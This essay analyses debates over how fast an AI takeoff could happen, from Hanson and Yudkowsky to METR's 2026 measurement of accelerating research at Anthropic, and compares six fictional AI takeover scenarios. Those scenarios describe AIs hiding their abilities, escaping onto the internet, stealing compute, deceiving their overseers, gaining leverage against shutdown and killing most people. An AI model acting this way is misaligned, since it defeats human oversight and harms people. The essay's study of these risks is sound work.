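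Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying to gain a runaway lead by using tools to build better tools. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could do this with computers, and by 1968 his team in California could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without gaining such a lead. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why one AI, or a small team of AIs, should be able to do without such a community.

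Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better software helped the engineers but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could improve its own thinking. He preferred to compare AI with the arrival of human brains, which did take over the world. He expected one system to race far ahead of everything else in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades.

This position keeps most of the fictional picture, including a single system, surprise and, in the shortest estimates, a timescale of hours. In one comment Yudkowsky imagined an AI that seizes "all the poorly defended computing power on the Internet" and then defends it against other AIs. Vinge's hackers do much the same in "True Names", the story that Yudkowsky said had shown him what to do with his life. But Yudkowsky had an economic reason for the idea, which also appears in Hanson's list of things that help one competitor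 pull ahead. If something valuable is easy to seize and defend, whoever seizes it first gains a further advantage. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that Vinge influenced him on this point.

Yudkowsky dropped the accidental awakening, since programmers deliberately build the AI he described. He also dropped the assumption that the AI must be a villain, because he thought a hard takeoff could turn out well or badly depending on the AI's goals.

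Hanson keeps much less of the fictional takeover story. His list also includes things that hold competitors together, such as shared standards, trade with one another, and leaks of information. He noted that the ancestors of today's life seem to have eliminated every other form of life on Earth, while farming and industry spread with far less inequality, mainly because information leaked more easily by then. He expected AI to spread more as farming and industry had. His opening posts argue from companies and economic history and mention no fiction.

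Even the gradual growth Hanson expected would be astonishingly fast. Yudkowsky later cited a 1998 paper in which Hanson predicted that the world economy might come to double in somewhere between a month and a year, compared with about 25 years now.

### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to make the dispute quantitative. He asked how much more intelligence a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself, and used the first nuclear reactor as an analogy to explain why the answer matters.

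In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At a k of 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes, and Fermi let it run for 28 minutes before shutting it down. The reaction grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons came out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took Fermi 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

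A process can look tame when it is very close to one that nobody could stop. Yudkowsky used the example to describe three possible futures. He said he didn't mean it as an argument by analogy, and he admitted that nobody understood intelligence as well as Fermi understood uranium.

In what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement is so much harder than the last that the process dies out. Even millions of copies of von Neumann would achieve only a little more than a single copy. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, AI gradually takes over more of the economy's thinking and growth speeds up. In an "intelligence explosion", the first AI to get good enough returns from improving itself rewrites its software and buys or steals more computers. It then works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to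 order, some within 72 hours. It uses those proteins to build molecular factories.

Part of that sequence has since happened, but in a different order. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and it was a specialised program that could do almost nothing else. Yudkowsky counts AlphaFold as a sudden jump in ability, but it also gave people years of access to an ability that the AI in his scenario would have been the first to use.

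He warned that each scenario was an illustration, and that "detailed storytelling" brings in many extra assumptions. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had argued for an intelligence explosion but declined to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story can be improbable even when each step is probable. If a novel's plot or a forecast has ten steps, and each has a 90 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has a 35 per cent chance.

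### Bostrom's minutes, months and decades

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divided takeoffs into three classes. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for an online reading group, lists them as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but couldn't exclude a slow one.

He described the speed with a simple formula:

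rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected the effort to rise as AI neared human level, because success would attract money. He expected it to rise faster after the crossover, his term for the point at which most of the effort comes from the system itself.

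The summary illustrates how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement arrives barely sooner. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, the same improvement would make them almost 10 per cent more productive.

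Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low. A new AI of human ability could quickly read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. A commenter on the summary asked why such an AI wouldn't have read most of the internet before reaching human level. The history of language models supports the commenter's point. Developers trained the models on enormous amounts of online text, and spent heavily on chips, long before the models could do a researcher's work, so developers have already used up much of the easy gain.

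Money may also matter less than Bostrom supposed. The summary compares renewable energy funding, which jumped around 1980, with several measures of the technology's progress and finds surprisingly little connection.

Like the fiction, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes the possibility of a takeoff lasting minutes and of a single project getting far ahead, but it weighs these against other possibilities. The book opens with his own fable about sparrows who plan to raise an owl before working out how to tame one, and it uses Asimov's Three Laws as an example of giving a machine fixed rules. Both examples are about control, and he derives the category of fast takeoff from his formula.

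### Christiano's four-year test

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued for a gradual takeoff in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) summarises Christiano's later argument with Yudkowsky and quotes his test for a slow takeoff, which is that world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

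That means growth of about 19 per cent a year before growth reaches 100 per cent, compared with roughly three per cent now. Such a takeoff could be over in well under a decade, so "slow" means only that people would see it coming. Christiano thought there was about a one in three chance that people wouldn't get even this much warning.

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving itself, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and people will use it because it is still useful. Yudkowsky replied that "before" might mean a month, or possibly an hour. Humans went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to building simple AI in about 10,000 years, which he called an eyeblink by the standards of evolution. Alexander roughly converts this to the timescale of AI research by equating the 500 million years since animals became complex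 with the 67 years or so of AI research, which makes 10,000 years about 12 hours.

Christiano answered that evolution was a poor guide because it had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology. A small change could therefore produce large gains in that skill. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities, so they should find them gradually.

On this point the evidence favours Christiano. AI systems that could write a little code were helping AI researchers by 2021, and by 2026 they were helping a great deal, so the mediocre stage has lasted years. Yudkowsky could still be right about the last stage, from very good to great. World output was still growing at its ordinary rate in the mid-2020s, so Christiano's economic test does not yet support him. Yudkowsky had predicted that regulation, or an AI that hid its abilities, might keep progress out of the economic figures until it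 was too late.

Christiano and Yudkowsky managed to agree on one bet, about whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky about twice as much, but only on how fast AI would improve at mathematics, which has little to do with whether a takeoff could happen within hours.

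Christiano's case, as Alexander quotes it, rests on economics, evolution and the history of inventions. In a 2019 essay, Christiano rejected the "stereotyped image" of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise, but did not say where people got it.

| | Time scale | Who leads | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Weeks or hours | One system | Little or none |
| Hanson (2008) | Faster and faster growth across the economy | Many firms and systems | Some time to react |
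| Bostrom (2014) | Probably somewhere between minutes and years | Possibly one project | Depends on the speed |
| Christiano (2018) | Years of visibly faster growth, more likely than not | Probably many | Probably years |

### Software that improves software

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the amount of research AI could do. They estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together these would let the number of AI systems doing research grow 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by less than five per cent.

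Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would start to rise steeply. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that this growth would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their title uses Good's term, but the process they describe is thousands of times slower than the "matter of hours" that Vinge took from Bear.

*Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes feedback loops by what AI improves. In a software explosion, AI improves only programs and training methods, using existing chips. A second kind adds AI that designs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion also adds AI that builds the chip factories. The hardware loops would start more slowly but could still become very fast. Before reaching physical limits, these loops could raise the effective computing power behind AI by 20 to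 30 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The software loop matters most for a fast takeoff because it doesn't require building a factory first. In related work, Davidson and Daniel Eth describe the loop's strength with a number called r. Each time total research effort to date doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

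Davidson and Tom Houlden later gave a central estimate of about 1.2 for r, with a wide range on both sides. They put the chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20 per cent. Both estimates concern progress over a whole year and don't predict what would happen within a single day.

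### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best measurement so far of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and drew on internal data and about fifteen interviews. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

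Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On an index that combines many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the amount of computation used to train the models had not caused the change. It thought AI had probably caused most of it.

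According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, or a bit under two fifths of total progress. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still have been moving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

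Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve fastest, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take some of the conclusion on trust.

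Still, many people had expected a smaller effect. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. At least according to the company's records, AI was helping to improve AI well before it could do so alone.

### Waiting for experiments

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because respondents gave them little thought.

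But both figures could be roughly right, because research takes computing time as well as people's time. A reader discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, works through a similar case. If half of a researcher's time goes on work other than coding, and nothing can replace that work, even instant coding can at most double the output. By the same reasoning, if people's work took 55 per cent of a project's time and computing took the rest, making the people 12 times as fast would make the whole project only twice as fast.

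An AI could get around this by running fewer, better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models do this on eight open-ended research tasks, such as training a language model or choosing its data. The model being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one every time, wrote the code. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours, within 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn gave 24 human experts the same assistant and limits, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

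The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached comparable scores with 2.3 times less computing than the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage had doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the chance that better experimental judgement alone would produce a runaway rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the trend covers only about three doublings.

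Other results in the same paper are less dramatic. The quality of the models' final answers, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models were reaching good answers sooner, but their final answers were not getting much better. The best human researchers repeated experiments to check whether an improvement was luck, but the models rarely did.

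None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The human submissions contained none either, so the result reflects the tasks as well as the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, which is often unknown in real research, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though with only four tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

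METR saw no clear evidence that a bottleneck in computing, data or ideas would stop progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### One leader or many

Davidson and colleagues think whether a single leader emerges depends on which feedback loop drives the intelligence explosion. A software explosion could happen inside one company, which would concentrate power in that company or in one country. A full-stack explosion needs chip designers, factories and power stations in many places, so it would spread the gains.

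Hanson's argument about leaks has become more relevant. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, explained the company's redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up risked giving other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Anthropic thought it could lose its lead if its methods leaked, which supports Hanson. But it was also trying to prevent such leaks, which would make a single leader more likely.

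The comparison with other developers is inconclusive. If Anthropic was accelerating by a factor of 1.9 and the field as a whole by 1.4, Anthropic might have been pulling ahead. But METR gave two other possible explanations for the difference. The earlier scores may have understated how good Anthropic's models were, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

Secrecy also affects how much warning people get. The acceleration is much harder to see in the models Anthropic has released than in those it has kept internal. Christiano expected a gradual takeoff to be obvious to everyone, but that requires somebody outside the company to see the gradual progress. In a second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. METR also thought those models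 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which Anthropic hadn't said.

### From ability to physical power

A superintelligent system still needs some way to affect the world. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario it orders proteins by mail, so it waits at least three days for the first delivery, and longer if an experiment fails. That is much faster than building a factory but much slower than Prime Intellect, which needs less than a minute to start moving matter.

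MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the delay to vary by field. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most. Drug development and particle physics would lag because their experiments are slow or expensive, and political institutions would lag too. To show the effect, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader.

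People fall behind even when technology takes years to change, which makes a takeover easier in one respect. A two-year takeoff would be slow compared with anything in Vinge or Bear, but many governments take longer than two years to pass a law and put it into effect.

A machine could also gain control without much intelligence. One commenter on the reading group's summary imagined a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that many powerful people would get richer if it stayed on and be ruined if it were switched off. It wouldn't need a takeoff, and people couldn't foresee this from measurements like METR's.

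### From months to hours

METR's result means the rate of progress has doubled roughly once. Making a year of progress at the old rate in an hour would require a rate nearly 8,800 times as high, or about 13 doublings. If each of the remaining twelve doublings took a year, the rate would reach that level in about 2038. If the next took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, all twelve would take less than a year. METR's result is compatible with both scenarios because it covers only one doubling and measures it imprecisely.

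The Forethought model gives a better idea of what a takeoff in hours would require. The table below assumes that AI does all the research, nobody adds chips, and experiments never delay the research. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 90 days.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until one takes less than a day | Total improvement in software by then | Time elapsed |
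|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 39 | About 550 billion times | 27 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 20 | About 1 million times | 14 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 13 | About 8,000 times | 10 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 10 | About 1,000 times | 8 months |

With r at the central estimate of 1.2, software would have to become hundreds of billions of times more efficient on the same chips before progress reached the pace in the stories. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that training might become another thousand times more efficient over a decade. The gain could be larger, but if it is only about that much, growth would end before it reached a timescale of days unless r is around 3. So a software explosion could easily happen without becoming a takeoff in hours. Even in the fastest case, eight months of acceleration would come first, though perhaps only the company's own staff would see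 it.

Training time is another obstacle to a takeoff in hours. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, or one every month or two. To take off in hours, an AI would have to make itself much more capable without another training run, or shorten the run to minutes. If METR returned and found that the rate had doubled again in six months, that would be much stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than the first doubling.

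## Forecasts written as stories

Muehlhauser and Salamon avoided detailed stories about the future because a long chain of events is improbable even when each event is likely. Others in the debate wrote them anyway, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who are better known for their formal arguments. A story has to explain how a program would get power over the physical world, which an equation for the growth of intelligence leaves out. Readers can then decide whether they believe the explanation.

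### Six takeovers

Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" (2008) includes a very short scenario about an AI that thinks far faster than people and can use the internet, but cannot handle physical objects. The AI learns to design proteins, orders some from laboratories by mail, and finds somebody willing to combine them. The result is a crude molecular machine that can build better ones. Yudkowsky thought this might take about a week once the AI could design the proteins. He offered the scenario as one imaginable route, to show that an AI might not have to wait for people to build it factories or robots.

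Bostrom reproduces this scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), next to a more general one of his own. In his version, programmers improve a seed AI until it is better at AI design than they are. It then improves itself and becomes superhuman in other fields. It prepares in secret, perhaps hiding its abilities and persuading people to give it more access, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it. Bostrom gives no dates. He wanted to explain how intelligence could turn into control, and he thought a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any he could describe.

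The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, and its AI, Prometheus. The team switches Prometheus on one morning, and by nightfall it has redesigned itself several times, but gaining power takes much longer. The team uses Prometheus to earn money from online piecework, then from films and inventions, and finally to run news channels and influence elections, until the team effectively governs the world. People carry out this takeover and keep Prometheus cut off from the internet throughout. Tegmark later considers how it might escape and rule in their place. He wanted readers to discuss what kind of future they would like, and didn't present the story as a forecast.

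*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, describes the fastest complete takeover of the six. Its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". A researcher at a fictional company starts a routine experiment, too small to fall under the reporting rules, in which a program searches for better ways to learn. The researcher then leaves for a bar. During the night the program finds a much better design by luck. It also reads an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, notices that the description fits it well, and starts to act like Clippy in case it is Clippy.

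Clippy copies itself to an outside computer, steals cryptocurrency, rents more computing power, and spreads to about a billion devices. On Monday, a closely supervised government AI works out what is happening and tells its overseers to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The overseers first check whether it is a false alarm, and Clippy destroys the government AI before they finish. Within a week of escaping, Clippy has trained a far more capable successor. The story's last three headings, starting with "1 Year", have no text under them.

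Branwen's stated aim was to imagine a hard takeoff "using solely known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". Most of the story keeps to this, but the last step doesn't. Training the successor on so many scattered, badly connected machines would normally take decades, so Clippy discovers a new method that takes days. The escape also seems too quick. Clippy's 50 terabytes would take four to five days to cross a one-gigabit link, yet it gets out overnight through a poorly written website.

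AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is longer and begins with much duller events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, had left OpenAI because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They said their goal was to predict accurately.

AI 2027 starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can do errands such as ordering a burrito. An invented American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. China steals one of its models, which makes OpenBrain afraid to slow down. By the end of 2027 its AI is superintelligent and has goals of its own. A committee of officials and executives sees warning signs and votes on whether to continue. In the "race" ending they continue, and the AI directs the construction of robots and factories for two years before killing almost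 everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to safer methods and, with some luck, gets an AI that does what people want.

The race ending also includes a peace deal in which America and China replace their rival AIs with one that serves both countries. Neither government realises that its own AI has already stopped serving it. Colossus and Guardian merged in much the same way in Jones's 1966 novel. The project lists trends, war games, expert advice and work at OpenAI as its sources, but no novels, so this is only a resemblance.

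The last of the six is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the successor to the Singularity Institute. A company called Galvanic leaves its new AI, Sable, working on hard mathematics problems overnight. Sable realises that its makers would not allow what it wants, and keeps its aims through further training. A copy later escapes, earns money, recruits people and causes an epidemic, which makes the survivors more dependent on AI. Sable becomes superintelligent only near the end. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to make an abstract argument feel real, and they say that actual events would go differently.

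| Story | Rise in ability | Gaining control | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky (2008) | Mostly before the story starts | About a week | To show one fast route |
| Bostrom (2014) | Not dated | A secret stage of unknown length, then a sudden move | To explain the stages |
| Tegmark (2017) | About a day | Apparently years | To start a discussion |
| Branwen (2022) | About a week | Between a week and a month | To imagine a hard takeoff with known methods |
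| *AI 2027*, race ending (2025) | About a year from automated coding | Nobody can stop the AI after 2027, and people die in 2030 | To predict |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | Mostly after the escape | Apparently years | To make an argument concrete |

### Why the later stories are slower

The time scales get longer, but not steadily, since Branwen's story came five years after Tegmark's and is far quicker. Branwen set out to write a hard takeoff, so the story had to be fast.

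One reason for the change is that the AIs in later stories have fewer shortcuts. Yudkowsky's 2008 AI gets molecular machines in a week and can then build whatever it likes. The AI in *AI 2027* needs power stations, chip factories and robots, the first of which have to come from factories that people build. By 2025, writers could also see that real AI companies took weeks to complete a training run and years to build a data centre.

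The recent machines also have trouble with their successors. Sable puts off making itself much more intelligent because it can't be sure that the result would still want the same things. In *AI 2027*, one AI holds back some of its ability to gain time to make the next version loyal. Good found much the same problem in a story before 1965, about a machine that wouldn't design a better one because it wanted to keep its job.

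The takeovers also differ in speed because a machine hurries only if it thinks somebody might stop it. Clippy considers hiding for years or even decades, which would improve its chances if nobody had noticed its escape. It can't tell whether anyone has, so it acts quickly. The AI in *AI 2027* is already running much of the economy with official approval and has little to fear. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast (episode 50) that the AI loses very little by waiting and wants to be sure it can survive without people. He also admitted that the group hadn't thought very hard about the exact timing, so 2030 is one of the story's less well-supported dates.

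Lifland put the point of no return in *AI 2027* at the end of 2027, when life still seems fairly normal. By that measure, the takeover lasts about a year from the automation of coding, and most people don't notice it. The early stories made takeovers frightening by leaving people no time to respond, whereas people in *AI 2027* have time but use it to compete with China.

### A takeoff that lasts for decades

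Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) is the best-known slow alternative to stories of fast takeover. It is probably the novel that Vinge cited that year as an example of a soft takeoff. It follows one family through the 21st century, with roughly a decade between chapters. At the start, an inventor named Manfred Macx gives away business ideas while lobsters' uploaded nervous systems ask him for help. By the fourth decade, machines do nearly all the thinking in the solar system, and the number of processors doubles about every eight months. Growth then stalls until people and machines start taking planets apart for material, and by the 2050s Mercury is gone.

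Companies become self-aware and start to prey on everyone else, and a new economic system grows too complicated for people to take part in without giving up being human. No single machine seizes power, but by the ninth decade the remaining humans are trying to leave the Earth before the new minds recycle it.

*Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the novel to people who expect a gradual takeoff with many competing AIs. It argues that these people tend to picture only the early years, when humans can still understand events, and never explain what would stop somebody from eventually releasing an uncontrolled superintelligence. Slow stories are harder to write because the author has to invent decades of politics and economics, which Stross had already done. The post acknowledges that he needed human characters whom readers could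 follow, but doubts that so many people would survive.

Stross replied in the comments that they don't. The narrator is the family's robot cat, a manipulative superintelligence that looks like a pet because it has found that this makes people easier to handle. Most of humanity is dead by the eighth chapter, and the survivors in the last chapter are simulations that the cat runs for its own purposes. The post's writer had missed or forgotten this, which is understandable because the cat has a motive to make events sound pleasant.

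Stross's book, which people recommend as a story of a nice slow takeoff, ends almost as badly as the race ending of *AI 2027*, but decades later. The people in it get much more warning, but they already depend on the new economy and never find a good moment to stop. Stross doesn't regard the book as a forecast. He told the forum that he was sceptical about the Singularity and that present-day AI was a bubble of hype.

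### The reception of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* got more public attention than any of the other five, partly because it named a year. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column published the week *AI 2027* came out, called it a "detailed fictional scenario". Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, recommended it while noting that nobody can be certain about the future. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a *Guardian* article, reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, dismissed *AI 2027* as a work of fiction.

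Calling the scenario fiction is accurate but doesn't show that it's wrong. Malcolm Murray, a co-author of the *International AI Safety Report*, made a more useful objection in the same article. He said that an AI would need many more practical skills to bring about such a scenario, and that the real world's enormous inertia would delay any complete change in society. This objection applies best to 2028 and 2029, when robots in the story build factories that build more robots, and less well to the rise in AI ability, most of which happens inside one company's data centres.

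The most detailed technical criticism came from a blogger called titotal, who examined the forecasting model behind the dates. One version assumed that each doubling in the length of tasks AI could handle would take about 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes four and a half, and the endless series fits into 50 months. The starting data therefore hardly matter, because task length reaches infinity at about the same date whether today's AI can handle tasks of an hour or of a second. Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points and that the group had adjusted the model, but he rejected the view that such exercises have little value.

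The story reached officials too. Antena 3 reported that Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in May 2025 while discussing the AI race with China. A member of the AI Futures Project testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, according to the project's list of posts. This is better evidence of access to officials than exists for most of the novels, but it doesn't show that the story changed a policy.

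Lifland was pleased by the attention but disappointed that many people fixed on the year 2027 and that few of the alternative scenarios readers sent in were as interesting as the group had hoped, even though it had offered prizes for them.

### Later, then sooner

*AI 2027* depicts superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which its authors considered the most likely single year. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was an even chance, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028 when the story came out.

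At the end of 2025 the group published a new model with later dates. The *Irish Examiner*'s *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that autonomous coding was now likely in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, and quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. But some of the apparent delay was a misunderstanding. Lifland told AXRP that the front page of the model originally showed his own, more cautious estimates, and that journalists had attributed them to Kokotajlo. A Romanian-language report also got the date of the scenario's ending wrong, giving the mid-2030s where the *Irish Examiner* had mid-2030.

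The forecast dates soon became earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding had progressed faster than they expected. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier, using new methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and how much money it earns. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic, the AI Futures Project posted an update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*.

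Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought this went a little too far. He put the chance of AI fully automating its own research in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He also reported that Christiano, who had argued in 2018 that people would probably get years of warning, now thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months and wanted a pause.

Over nineteen months, the group's forecast moved later by a year or two and then most of the way back. That is a large swing for an event that was less than three years away at the start. The story's text did not change, so readers in January 2026 and in November saw the same dates, stated just as confidently.

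### Checking the dates

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own work and found that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that pace, the superintelligence that the scenario predicted for December 2027 would arrive in the middle of 2029. Progress varied widely between the quantities. One of the graders said in a comment at Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The speed-up of research was behind, mostly because the group had revised its estimate of how large the speed-up had been to begin with.

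By late 2026 research looked closer to schedule. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. METR's estimates for Anthropic imply that AI was making overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. If algorithms account for about half of all progress and computing power for the rest, as *AI 2027* assumes, algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast to produce that effect. This is between the scenario's two figures, so research was roughly on schedule, but METR's range was wide enough to put it well ahead or well behind.

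The scenario predicted that the stock market would rise 30 per cent in 2026. On 4 December the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, stood at 24,187, according to Xinhua, only about 4 per cent higher than at the start of the year. Even at its record in October, the index had risen about 19 per cent.

Other claims are too vague to grade. In the scenario, the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil" by late 2026, a description that would fit either a hiring slump or a shortage of people who can manage AI.

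Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In it he correctly predicted AI models that reason step by step, export controls on chips and training runs costing $100 million. This record is a reason to take the early part of *AI 2027* seriously, but it is weaker evidence for the later part. The earlier scenario mostly continued existing trends, while *AI 2027* continues them for about two years and then describes AI changing them. *AI 2027* warns that its forecast becomes much more uncertain after 2026.

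### What detail costs

Ten independent steps that are each 90 per cent likely have about a 35 per cent chance of all happening. With twenty such steps the chance is 12 per cent, and with ten steps at 80 per cent it is 11 per cent. Real steps are rarely independent (an AI good at coding is more likely to be good at hacking), so the true figure may be higher. But *AI 2027* has far more than ten steps, and many are much less likely than 90 per cent.

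A single detail can make the whole story unlikely. The authors had to choose a goal for their AI, and they made it value power and resources for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent. The complete story can't be more likely than that, even if everything else in it is certain.

The ending can still be much more likely than the story, because an AI with a different goal might also take over. If twenty stories each have a 2 per cent chance and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 40 per cent. Anyone who uses a scenario as evidence about the ending has to estimate how many other stories end the same way and how many end better, which the scenario itself doesn't show.

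Choosing the most likely event at every point does not help either. Lifland gave the example of a very strange event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out. Yet the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is about 63 per cent, so a story in which nothing strange happens is less likely than one in which something does. Lifland thought the group had probably included too few strange events, although adding more would have given critics more to attack.

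A finished story is also harder to change than a number in a spreadsheet. Kokotajlo's median had already moved later before publication, but shifting every event in the plot by a year would have been a lot of work, so the dates mostly stayed. The plot also shows only one speed, with about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. Lifland's median for that step is two years, and he gives it about a one in five chance of taking more than ten. According to a note in the scenario, the rise could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster, but a reader caught up in the plot can easily miss it.

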